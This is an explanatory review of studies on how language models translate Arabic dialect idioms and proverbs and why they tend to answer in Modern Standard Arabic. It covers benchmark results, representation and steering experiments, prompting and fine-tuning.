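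Six worked examples closed between 31% and 43% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models on isolated expressions. Six examples can't teach a model what hundreds of other idioms mean, and the researchers removed the expressions used in the examples from the test. The models must therefore have already known many of the meanings but translated literally, even though the task was to give the intended meaning. *Beyond Literal Meaning*, by Thmer, Al-Laith and Shoaib, also found that worked examples improved all seven models tested on Yemeni proverbs.

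In a second test, the models chose between the literal and the intended translation of each expression. Guessing would give 50%, but without examples ALLaM-7B chose the intended translation only 32% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 39%, so both usually chose the literal one. With six examples, Sonnet reached 97%, GPT-4.1 rose from 61% to 96%, and ALLaM reached 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 45% to 50%, about what it would get by giving the same letter every time, so with examples it probably wasn't choosing between the translations.

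The 97% score shows only that models can easily learn to expect a figurative meaning, not that they knew the idioms. One option was always literal, so a model that had learned to avoid literal wording could pick "He is an evasive person" over "There is dough in his belly" without understanding the Moroccan Arabic.

The researchers also classified the errors in 100 translations by each of three models. A translation could have more than one kind of error.

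| | GPT-4.1 | Atlas-Chat 9B | Jais 590M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 34 | 3 |
| Too literal | 43 | 41 | 18 |
| Changed meaning | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Invented content | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Omission or other | 0 | 5 | 14 |

GPT-4.1 made 43 incorrect translations and received 43 labels for literalness, so apparently every mistake was at least partly a literal translation. A model has to understand the dialect words to translate an idiom literally, so vocabulary was rarely GPT-4.1's problem. It was a bigger problem for Atlas-Chat 9B, which turned a proverb meaning "like mother, like son" into one about a child wearing a bib. The smallest model mostly wrote something unrelated to the original.

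Some of the literal translations are better than the labels suggest. GPT-4.1 translated one sentence as describing a man who buys fish while they are still in the sea and discusses the furniture before he has built the house. An English reader would understand that easily, and Jawaher's own translators might have translated it the same way.

### Not knowing the meaning

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 325 Egyptian idioms from a book published in 1949. When the models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect explanation, they were right 76% of the time on average, and GPT-4o was right 94% of the time. But when they had to write the explanation themselves, they averaged only 2.19 out of 5, and even GPT-4o averaged 2.90, where 2 meant a significant misunderstanding and 3 a partial one.

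The difference is partly due to the format, since a model can often rule out a wrong explanation without knowing the idiom. A second language model scored the written explanations, but it does not seem to have been too harsh, because human raters gave a sample of them slightly lower scores. The results still call for caution because some of the idioms are old enough that many Egyptians today might not be able to explain them either, and the study has no scores for people.

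Another of their tests depended less on wording. Three Egyptians labelled 150 idioms as positive, negative or neutral and agreed on 104. The models matched those labels 50% of the time when they saw only the idiom and 72% when they saw its explanation. They could therefore often judge the tone once they had the meaning, but failed to get the meaning from the idiom. The difference was small for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 84% and 89%.

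The newest models in these tests still miss many Gulf expressions. In *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), native Saudi speakers wrote 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. The team broke each correct answer into separately scored points and deducted points for errors a model introduced, so a score could be negative.

| Model | Average score | Best question | Worst question |
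|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 80.6% | −21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 88.9% | −44.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 79.4% | −6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 76.5% | −24.2% |

The hardest question was about a father who tells his child *kubb al-'asha*, literally "tip out the dinner". People in the Hijaz, in western Saudi Arabia, use the expression to demand the whole truth, much like "spill the beans" in English. Gemini 3.7 scored 45% on this question, and the other three models scored between −18% and −24%. Another question used *azrag* (أزرق), which means "dash" in a request to run to the shop but is spelled like the word for "blue". This question has more to do with dialect vocabulary than with figurative language, but the benchmark combines the two.

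The models seldom made up a meaning altogether. Of the 466 errors the scorers recorded, 11% were fabrications, 18% were omissions and 37% were what the researchers call ambiguous framing, which includes the wrong tone and misleading emphasis. That last category is very broad, and the study did not measure how consistently people applied it. The scores are low by design, because the researchers revised or discarded any question that a trial model answered perfectly. Only two of the 31 questions ask for a translation. So the results show that even strong models know some Saudi expressions only vaguely, but they don't show how often a Saudi user would get a bad translation.

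### Finding an equivalent proverb

*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model can explain a proverb and whether it can find one with the same lesson in another language. It contains 39,838 proverbs, about 25,000 of them in Arabic dialects. Native speakers explained each proverb without its imagery, and linked it to an English proverb only if both taught the same lesson in normal use. In the linking task, the model sees a proverb and has to supply a recognised proverb in the target language.

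All seven models tested had trouble with dialect proverbs, especially with linking them to other proverbs that teach the same lesson. But the scoring probably exaggerates this difficulty, because it compares each answer with one approved proverb, and a language often has several for the same lesson. For example, "The cure was worse than the disease" would get no credit if the approved answer were "Out of the frying pan into the fire".

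Proverbs also vary a great deal within Arabic. Jawaher gives six countries' versions of a saying about how easily long-term savings can disappear:

| Country | What the small animal gathers in a year... |
|---|---|
| Egypt, Libya | ...a camel takes in its hoof |
| Iraq | ...a camel carries in its hoof |
| Algeria, Qatar | ...a camel eats in one bite |
| Tunisia | ...a camel carries off in its mouth |

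The small animal in the camel proverb is an ant everywhere except Qatar, where it is a bird. This variation helps a model understand an unfamiliar version, but it makes it harder to test what the model has memorised. Attia and colleagues removed the last word of each proverb and asked models to supply it. The models completed 75% of the English proverbs and 11% of the Arabic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, completed 94% in English and 36% in Arabic. The models have clearly memorised English proverbs much better, but a model that had learned the Egyptian ending of the camel proverb would be marked wrong on the Tunisian version.

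A model translating into a dialect must also choose an idiom that suits the situation. In the closest test of this, also by Attia and colleagues, models filled a gap in an Egyptian sentence with one of two idioms. They chose the right one 64% of the time on average, compared with 79% when choosing the right explanation of the same 150 idioms. The gap-filling task may have been harder because an annotator had picked a plausible wrong idiom for each sentence, whereas the wrong explanations were machine-written. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right idiom 85% of the time. A translator can avoid the risk by using plain words, but the result may sound less natural.

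### Figurative language or dialect?

Attia and colleagues gave the same kind of multiple-choice test in English and Arabic, which allows a rough comparison. The 198 Arabic proverbs come from Jawaher, and almost all are in dialect.

| Models | English proverbs | Arabic proverbs | Egyptian idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | 93.4% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Nine general-purpose open models | 91.3% | 83.6% | 71.0% |
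| Six Arabic-centred open models | 87.4% | 81.2% | 68.7% |

The commercial models did no worse on Arabic proverbs than on English ones. The open general-purpose models made almost twice as many errors on Arabic proverbs as on English ones, and more than three times as many on Egyptian idioms. The wrong answers came from different sources in the two languages, so small differences between the languages' results mean little. The idioms average 2.8 words and the proverbs 5.2, so the idioms give a model less context. Proverbs are also more fixed and widely repeated, which makes them easier to memorise.

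Comparing dialect proverbs with MSA ones would be fairer, but this is possible only on a tiny scale. When Attia and colleagues broke down the Jawaher results by country, the models did best on Emirati, MSA, Libyan and Omani proverbs and worst on Sudanese, Mauritanian, Qatari and Yemeni ones, so MSA had no clear advantage over the easiest dialects. But each variety had only about ten proverbs, and many proverbs are shared between countries.

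For the strongest models, most of the difficulty seems to come from figurative language in general. GPT-4.1 usually interpreted the Moroccan words correctly but missed the figure of speech, and GPT-5 chose culturally suitable replies as often in dialect as in MSA in Al Kautsar and colleagues' conversations. Smaller models misread dialect words as well as idioms. Dialect still adds difficulty for strong models when an expression is local and rarely written down, as the Saudi questions show. None of these studies pairs each idiom with a plain sentence of the same meaning in the same dialect, so it isn't possible to measure precisely how much of the difficulty comes from dialect and how much from figurative language.

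Figurative language can't account for much of the gap measured on MADAR, since its tourist phrases contain few idioms. Idioms should have a larger effect in conversations, television dialogue and social media, where people use them more.

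## Why models asked for dialect answer in the standard language

Models asked to write in a dialect often answer entirely in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). A lack of dialect text in the training data doesn't fully explain this, because the same model can often understand a dialect well and write it fluently once a user insists. Researchers have suggested two other possible causes. Post-training may teach models to answer in formal Arabic, or models may process every dialect internally as a kind of MSA. The evidence about post-training is suggestive but limited. Tests have found that models' internal processing of MSA and the dialects overlaps heavily, but not that MSA dominates.

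### Nine models and eight dialects

Robinson and colleagues described the problem in a December 2024 study that later work builds on. They tested Cohere's Command R and Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base and a post-trained version, along with GPT-4o and two Arabic-centred models, AceGPT and SILMA. They covered the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco.

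Some prompts were in English and asked for an answer in a named dialect. Others were in a dialect, and a good answer would use the same dialect even though the prompt didn't ask for it. To make the dialect prompts, the researchers inserted travel phrases, encyclopedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics into instructions such as "Write a story beginning with this line". Native speakers had translated the instructions into all eight dialects.

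The researchers scored the answers with ADI2, which multiplies a text's dialectness score (ALDi) by the probability that it comes from the requested country. Neighbouring dialects often share sentences, so the researchers also calculated a regional version, which adds up the probabilities for all the countries in the region. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate both scores for four answers to a request for Syrian.

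| Answer | ALDi | Probability of Syria | Probability of the Levant | ADI2 | Regional ADI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctively Syrian | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Could be Syrian, Jordanian or Palestinian | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| MSA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fluent Moroccan | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A perfect ADI2 score of 1 is not a realistic target, because many ordinary dialect sentences are fairly close to MSA. The native speakers who translated for Al Kautsar and colleagues averaged 0.61 for dialectness, so flawless answers might average only about 0.6 on ADI2.

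Even allowing for that, the models did badly. Almost all the average scores were below 0.5 when the prompts were in dialect. With English prompts, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. The base models, AceGPT and Llama 3.1 could not do the English task. In the hardest dialects, no model scored above 0.2 on any kind of text in either task.

Most of these failures were answers in MSA. Across the results, ADI2 and ALDi correlated at 0.99 for English prompts and 0.91 for dialect prompts. Some correlation is inevitable because ALDi is one of the two factors in ADI2. But if models had often answered in the wrong country's dialect, many answers would have had a high ALDi and a low ADI2, and the correlation would have been much weaker. Robinson and colleagues also read the answers and found that the models usually wrote pure MSA and only occasionally something more dialectal.

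### Understanding without writing

The models understood the dialects better than they wrote them. Translations from dialect into English scored higher than translations from English into dialect, although part of that gap may arise because English references are easier to match word for word. Human ratings support the finding more directly. Two Egyptians and a Syrian rated Command R+ and GPT-4o on samples of 50 prompts. Both models wrote fluent Arabic, preserved meaning when translating and mostly did what the prompts asked, but they often wrote in the wrong variety of Arabic.

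None of the correlations between how fluent and how dialectal the answers were rated was significantly negative, so the models don't seem to write dialect clumsily when they do write it. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and contained few strongly dialectal answers.

The models also did poorly at translating between MSA and the dialects. On encyclopedia sentences, they rarely beat the baseline of copying the source unchanged, and their output was often further from the reference than the source was. This baseline is hard to beat because some of the dialect references are already close to MSA, and a good translation worded differently from the reference gets little credit. On travel phrases, translations from MSA into dialect scored poorly.

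One of the researchers' conversations with GPT-4o in Egyptian shows that the model could write the dialect. All the researcher's messages had dialectness scores above 0.8, but GPT-4o's seven replies scored 0.19, 0, 0.64, 0.30, 0, 0 and 0.75. The third reply began with three Egyptian words meaning "sure, no problem" and then switched to MSA. In the fifth, the model offered to continue in Egyptian but made the offer in pure MSA. It switched to Egyptian only after the researcher objected to particular MSA words and told it to speak Egyptian from then on.

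Robinson and colleagues then looked for features of a prompt that lead a model to answer in dialect, and found no strong ones. The choice of dialect accounted for 11.5% of the variation in ADI2 for dialect prompts and 13.1% for English prompts. The choice of model accounted for 3.8% and 6.7% respectively, and the type of text and the wording of the instruction for less than 2% each. The dialectness of the prompt correlated only modestly (0.31) with that of the answer. Prompts close to MSA almost never produced strongly dialectal answers, but strongly dialectal prompts produced anything from pure MSA to full dialect. The researchers had suspected that much of the variation not explained by dialect or model was due to chance, since a model picks its words partly at random.

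Some of the answers in MSA may have been appropriate. One instruction asked for an exam question and another for a version suited to a general audience, and many Arabs would write both in MSA. But the choice of instruction made little difference to the scores, so this can explain only a small part of the pattern.

### Naming the dialect

When a prompt asks only for a translation into "Arabic", MSA is a reasonable answer. Jon and colleagues compared prompts and showed how much it helps to name the dialect instead. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU scores.

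| Reference translations | Prompt asks for "Arabic" | Prompt names the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Palestinian | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Jordanian | 5.7 | 20.7 |
| Lebanese | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| MSA | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |

Adding the word "Egyptian" to the prompt nearly quadruples the Egyptian score. The MSA score hardly changes, which fits the assumption that the model already treated "Arabic" as MSA. GPT-4.1-mini can therefore do far better on Egyptian than it does by default if the user names the dialect.

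Naming the dialect in the prompt doesn't work for every model. Several of the multilingual models that Jon and colleagues tested often wrote MSA anyway, as EuroLLM-9B did in the Egyptian check. This may have a different cause from writing MSA when the prompt names no variety, which could be a convention the model learned in training. A model that writes MSA despite a request for dialect may not know the dialect well enough to write it, or may not connect the dialect's name with the right words.

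### What post-training may change

If nearly all the Arabic post-training examples are in MSA, including the answers to questions in dialect, a model can learn to answer in MSA whatever variety the user writes in. Robinson and colleagues argue that this is likely, because pretraining data probably includes many dialects while post-training examples are mostly formal. Three of the four researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models, but their paper doesn't report how much of those models' post-training data is in each variety.

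The evidence comes from comparing base and post-trained versions of the same models on prompts in dialect. The base version of Command R+ was among the three best models and base Command R came just behind them, while the post-trained versions of both were in the weaker group. Human raters also gave base Command R+ higher marks for dialect than the post-trained version, but found that the base model often failed to do what the prompt asked and wrote less fluently.

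The comparison has serious weaknesses. A base model only continues text, and the most likely continuation of an Egyptian prompt is also in Egyptian, so the model may use the right dialect without answering the request. The base models also tended to repeat the prompt. Robinson and colleagues deleted these copies before calculating ADI2, but near-copies may have remained, and the human raters' instructions did not require them to lower the dialect rating for copying.

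The drop also appeared in only one family of models. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 did about as well as its base version, and both were among the three best, which suggests that post-training doesn't always push models towards MSA. Meta may have used different examples, or the effect may depend on details of Cohere's training.

The base models could not follow the English prompts, and the researchers left them out of the translation tests, which also require following instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't directly show whether post-training makes translation into dialect worse.

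A preference for MSA can also exist before post-training. In the probability test by Eida and colleagues, every model except Nile-Chat-4B favoured MSA sentences over Egyptian ones. For one of these models, Jasmine-350M, the lack of dialect in its pretraining text is enough to explain the preference. Post-training could then strengthen or weaken such a preference, depending on the examples. Jais-2-70B scored almost perfectly for dialect in Jon and colleagues' Egyptian check, but its developers had added dialect text in both pretraining and post-training, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

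### Do models process dialect as MSA?

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers, called its representation, and the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's representation. Some researchers have argued that multilingual models work internally in something close to English, even when they read and write other languages. If models processed the dialects through MSA in a similar way, that could explain why they answer in MSA.

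Sallouh and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 with MADAR sentences in MSA and the dialects of 25 cities. They tested two older multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, on 400 sentences per variety. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and ArabianGPT, a small model trained mostly on Arabic, on 100 per variety.

They first measured how clearly a model separates the varieties. At each layer, they used a clustering program to group the representations without telling it which variety each came from. They then calculated the normalised mutual information between the groups and the varieties, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM, far lower than for clearly distinct languages. The varieties had not merged completely, however, since a simple classifier could still identify them from the representations more often than chance.

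Heavy overlap doesn't prove that MSA dominates, because all the varieties might overlap with each other to a similar degree. To test for dominance, the researchers took each token x from a dialect sentence and compared it with every competing variety c:

Λ(x, c) = p(own dialect | x) ÷ p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the estimated probability that the token's representation belongs to variety c. If a token from a Cairo sentence has probability 0.06 of being Cairene and 0.04 of being MSA, Λ is 1.5, and the token is closer to its own dialect. A value below 1 means it is closer to the competitor. About 30% of the comparisons were below 1, and this share barely changed from layer to layer. When the researchers applied the method to distinct languages, the share peaked in the middle layers.

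They also calculated a dominance score for each variety, which is the average probability assigned to it for tokens from all the other varieties. If no variety were favoured, each of the 26 would score 1/26, or about 0.038. The scores stayed close to that figure in every layer, so tokens from the dialects did not drift towards MSA or any other variety. Sallouh and colleagues conclude that something else causes the MSA answers, such as the amount of MSA in the training data, its consistent spelling or preferences learned in post-training. They did not test these alternatives.

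The method could miss a modest effect. It compares each token with the token at the same position in the parallel sentence, but MSA tends to put the verb first where the dialects put the subject first, and the same sentence can have different numbers of tokens in different varieties. Many of the comparisons must involve words that don't correspond, which would add noise and could push the dominance scores towards an even split. The researchers point out that the peak for distinct languages shows the method can detect a strong effect, but this doesn't show that it would detect a weaker one between closely related varieties.

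The study's choice of models is also a problem. One of the five, mGPT, predicted Egyptian Wikipedia articles far better than MSA ones in Nagoudi and colleagues' tests, so MSA is unlikely to dominate in it. The study also examined how models represent sentences they read, but the default to MSA appears when they write. It did not measure whether the five models had that default.

### Separating the dialects from MSA

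An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, argued that heavy overlap with MSA holds models back when they write dialect, and tested the claim by reducing the overlap. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to rewrite MADAR sentences from MSA into the dialects of 25 cities and back again. During the fine-tuning, they did the following:

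1. They trained a classifier to tell MSA from the dialects by looking at the model's representations.
2. From the classifier's weights, they worked out which directions in the representations distinguish MSA. Together these directions form what they call the MSA subspace.
3. They added a penalty that grew with the part of each representation that lay in those directions.
4. They periodically retrained the classifier, because the directions shift as the model learns.

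The quantity that training tried to reduce was

total loss = prediction error + 0.01 × average size of the representations within the MSA subspace

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores are chrF++, which is chrF with matches of single words and word pairs added.

| Output | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.9 | 21.8 |
| Doha | 21.8 | 25.6 |
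| Beirut | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Rabat | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| Tunis | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Average of the five cities | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.0 points across all 25 dialects. Cairo gained the most, at 4.9 points, and Tunis gained nothing. Elshabrawy and colleagues explain that Tunis and Beirut were already the furthest from MSA in the model's representations, so the penalty had less to correct. The model's MSA score fell from 18.4 to 15.8 on what appears to be translation from English, even though the researchers had trained it in both directions to keep it from improving its dialect at the expense of its MSA.

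The experiment changed the model and observed the effect, so it is better evidence about causes than a correlation. But the scores are very low. In Jon and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to a plain request for Arabic, presumably mostly in MSA, scored 32.5 chrF against Egyptian references. The measures and test sets differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the improved Gemma still wrote poor Cairene. The only baseline in the main comparison was also ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on some other set of directions might have helped too, for example by stopping the model from memorising its small training set.

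Elshabrawy and colleagues also found that some closeness to MSA is useful. They compared four models, including Qwen3-14B and the 30-billion-parameter Jais, on the same rewriting task without fine-tuning. In the early and middle layers, dialects whose representations pointed in a similar direction to MSA's tended to score better. The researchers suggest that a model needs the overlap to draw on what it has learned from MSA, and needs separation to keep the dialect's own features.

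The two studies are largely compatible. Sallouh and colleagues found that MSA and the dialects overlap and that no variety is at the centre. Elshabrawy and colleagues found that reducing the dialects' overlap with MSA improves dialect output in a small model. Overlap could cause errors even if no variety dominates, because a model that barely separates two varieties can easily write a word from the wrong one. If so, separating Cairene from Beiruti might also help, but neither study tried this. The studies use the word "dominance" differently. Elshabrawy and colleagues use it for the effect of MSA on dialect writing, while Sallouh and colleagues reserve it for a one-way pull, which their test did not find.

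### Steering a model towards a dialect

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to change models' representations while they were writing, without further training. The experiments used two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B.

One method works on individual neurons, the units within a layer that switch on for some inputs and not for others. The researchers looked for neurons that were often active for one variety and rarely for the rest. They then multiplied the activity of those linked to the requested dialect by two in ALLaM and by four in Fanar. The other method, called vector steering, works on the whole representation. For thousands of MADAR sentences, the researchers subtracted the model's average representation of the MSA version from that of the dialect version, and averaged the differences:

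v = average of (representation of dialect sentence − representation of MSA sentence)

They added a multiple of the vector v to the representation at one layer while the model wrote the first 30 tokens of its answer. They compared both methods with leaving the model alone and with explicitly asking for the dialect. The table shows ADI2 scores, all for prompts written in dialect.

| Model | Dialect | No change | Explicit request | Neurons | Vector |
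|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | Egyptian | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| | Moroccan | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | Syrian | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| | Saudi | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Fanar-1-9B | Egyptian | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| | Moroccan | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| | Syrian | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| | Saudi | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

By default, Fanar answered Egyptian prompts almost entirely in MSA, even though it could write Egyptian. It produced a good deal of the dialect after either an explicit request or vector steering. An explicit request worked at least as well as steering in six of the eight rows on this measure, and almost as well for Fanar's Egyptian, so users have little need for steering, which is useful instead for showing how a model encodes the choice of dialect.

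Eight human annotators rated 7,200 outputs and confirmed that vector steering made the answers less formal. For Fanar's Egyptian answers, average formality fell from 4.95 to 2.39 out of 5. The annotators found Fanar's steered Moroccan answers more authentic but less fluent and coherent, and the overall rating fell from 3.01 to 2.66. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the automatic judge, rated the same Moroccan answers as an improvement.

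Starting an answer in dialect makes a model more likely to continue in dialect, because each new word depends on the words before it. ALLaM needed steering for only the first 10 to 20 tokens, after which it kept writing in the dialect. However, Fanar kept improving with longer steering, and GPT-4o's third reply in the Egyptian conversation opened in dialect but went back to MSA.

Turning down the neurons linked to MSA did not consistently help and sometimes made the output worse. If those neurons had been suppressing the dialect, turning them down should have brought it out. The dialect neurons made up less than 1% of the neurons in the part of the model examined, and accounted for only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction v. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of a dialect is spread over far more of its representation than a few neurons.

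In a harder test, the researchers wrote the prompts in MSA and tried to steer the answers into dialect. Boosting neurons had no effect, with an ADI2 of zero. Vector steering raised ALLaM's ADI2 to 0.29 for Moroccan, 0.22 for Egyptian, and between 0.05 and 0.11 for Lebanese, Syrian, Qatari and Saudi. Fanar reached 0.10 at most. The prompt's variety evidently has a strong influence on the answer's variety, as Robinson and colleagues had found for prompts close to MSA.

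These results are consistent with the varieties overlapping heavily without MSA dominating the dialects. A model can represent individual sentences in different varieties similarly, while the average difference over thousands of sentences still points reliably from MSA to a dialect. The direction of v had settled after about 4,000 sentence pairs. MSA also shared few neurons with the dialects. Its overlap with them averaged 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 between dialects. MSA therefore looks more distinct here than in Sallouh and colleagues' clustering, perhaps because the neuron method selects what is specific to each variety. This distinctness does not show that MSA dominates, and the neuron results give no sign that the models process dialect through MSA before producing output.

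### Newer models

Every model that these researchers examined internally is small or several generations old. Outsiders can't inspect the representations of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the only evidence about those models is their output. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored the translations from MSA into thirteen dialects separately for meaning and dialect, each from 1 to 5.

| Translation by | Meaning | Dialect and register |
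|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.92 | 4.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.52 | 4.51 |
| Native speakers | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| ALLaM-7B | 4.20 | 3.02 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 4.01 | 2.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.42 | 1.51 |
| Jais-7B | 4.02 | 1.48 |

Jais-7B, Fanar and ALLaM preserve the meaning about as well as the native speakers but do much worse on dialect, the pattern Robinson and colleagues found in 2024. This gap has almost disappeared in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 rated its own translations, but the dialectness scores are consistent with its ratings, as both models' translations were at least as dialectal as the native speakers'. GPT-5's BLEU score was also more than twice that of the models that stayed in MSA, whereas the 2024 models had struggled to outscore a program that returned the MSA sentence unchanged.

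These prompts all named the country and region, so the test shows that the newer models no longer fall back on MSA when a request is explicit, at least in short conversations about everyday life. We still don't know from this test how they reply to someone who simply starts writing in Egyptian, which is when GPT-4o kept returning to MSA.

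## What narrows the gap, and what that shows about its causes

Each attempt to narrow the gap also tests a possible cause. A few examples in a prompt can teach a model very little vocabulary, so if they improve its dialect translations, the model already had some ability it wasn't using. If training on a few thousand more dialect sentences helps, the model had either seen too little dialect or been trained to avoid it. The results rarely point clearly to one cause, because most methods change several things at once and many test sentences resemble the training data.

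### Examples in the prompt

Robinson and colleagues gave Command R+ five examples, each pairing a request with an answer in the right dialect. Of the three models they analysed in detail, it was the weakest at writing dialect. Its ADI2 score, which combines dialectness with the probability of the right country, rose for every task and every type of text. The number of examples correlated more strongly with ADI2 for English prompts (0.32) than for dialect prompts (0.12), probably because an English request contains no dialect for the model to imitate. The experiment covered only one model, and ADI2 doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

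Beidas, Mohi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-dialectal Arabic translation*, found no such gain for Tunisian. They had three models translate MADAR sentences from MSA, with and without examples in the prompt. They call the version with examples few-shot, although their methods section describes a prompt with a single example. The table gives BLEU multiplied by 100.

| Model | Without an example | With an example |
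|---|---|---|
| Bard | 25 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 20 |

GPT-4's score dropped because, with the longer prompt, it translated about 35% of the sentences into English. If those scored zero, the other 65% must have averaged about 31, which is better than the 25 it scored without an example. The example may therefore have improved GPT-4's Tunisian translations while making it more likely to answer in the wrong language. GPT-4 also gave some English answers for Lebanese without any example, so the way the researchers set up their requests may be part of the cause.

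Examples in the prompt also do little for translation in the other direction. Alabdullah, Han and Lin (2025), in *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation*, had six models translate 600 MADAR sentences from Levantine, Gulf and Egyptian dialects into MSA. Compared with a plain request, giving three examples per dialect raised five models' chrF++ scores by less than 0.6 points, and none of these gains was significant. It lowered GPT-3.5's score by 2.6 points, which was significant. The paper calls few-shot prompting the best strategy, but its significance tests support this only against more elaborate prompts. Naming the source dialect instead of writing "Dialectal Arabic" helped more, raising GPT-4o's score by 1.4 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.3.

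Examples seem to help most when a model makes a recurring error, such as answering in MSA or translating Moroccan idioms word for word. They have less to correct when the model is translating into MSA, which it already tends to write. Examples also added only about 2% to the response time in Alabdullah and colleagues' timings with a Gemma model. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own translation took four times as long and brought no significant gain.

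### Fine-tuning on translated sentences

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Changing every parameter of a large model takes expensive hardware, so these studies mostly use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each large table of numbers W in the model as it is and learns a small correction:

new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a wide, short table with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. Alabdullah and colleagues used 16 for both r and α. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers, but training adjusts only the 96,000 in A and B.

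They applied this to Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose Google model, and tested it on 1,200 sentences, 70% from MADAR and 30% from social media.

| Training data | Sentence pairs | chrF++ into MSA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.4 |
| MADAR travel phrases | 43,000 | 43.4 |
| Travel phrases and social media posts | 62,775 | 49.9 |
| The same, plus GPT-4o paraphrases and MSA–MSA pairs | 110,775 | 46.9 |

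GPT-4o scored 44.6 on the same test without fine-tuning, so the small fine-tuned model beat a far larger one. But the training and test sentences came from the same two collections, so the small model may have learned how those particular translators write, which GPT-4o had no chance to do. The same problem affected the banking competition, where a tiny fine-tuned system beat a much larger general-purpose model on some dialects.

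Some of the gain must come from something other than familiarity with the translators. On a smaller test of 600 travel phrases, Gemma scored between 40.6 and 45.6, depending on the settings, after training on travel phrases alone. It scored 49.2 after the researchers added the social media posts, which had different authors and a different style.

Another experiment compared a Gemma model trained on all three dialects with one trained only on the Egyptian pairs. On Egyptian, the joint model scored 42.7 and the Egyptian-only model scored 38.6. Alabdullah and colleagues credit the vocabulary and grammar that the dialects share. But the joint model was trained on 43,000 pairs and the Egyptian-only model on 12,200, so it isn't clear whether the mixture was better than 43,000 Egyptian pairs would have been. The result does show that adding Levantine and Gulf pairs improves Egyptian translation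 when no more Egyptian pairs are available.

More data did not always help. Adding the paraphrases lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by three points, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma trained on the same enlarged set scored 16.8, down from 48.5 without them. The researchers blame repetitive wording, which they think affects larger models more. A drop that large in one run could also come from a training fault. Training on the travel phrases three times instead of once lowered the score on the smaller test from 45.6 to 40.6, a sign that the model was memorising them.

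These experiments test only translation into MSA, which was already the easier direction, and not writing in dialect. They show that models, at least at this size, do not understand the dialects as well as they could, and that parallel text helps.

### Thirteen dialects and far fewer examples

Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned three general-purpose models, again including Gemma-2-9B, and tested them in both directions on ArabCulture-Dialogue. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns are GPT-5's ratings, from 1 to 5, for keeping the meaning and for using the right variety.

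| Direction | Model | BLEU | Meaning | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA to dialect | Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 → 13.5 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 1.3 → 2.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 11.5 → 12.2 | 3.4 → 2.1 | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 → 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.5 | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Dialect to MSA | Gemma-2-9B | 31.9 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 3.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 26.5 → 28.5 | 2.9 → 2.1 | 2.7 → 3.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 → 10.8 | 2.7 → 1.7 | 2.6 → 3.1 |

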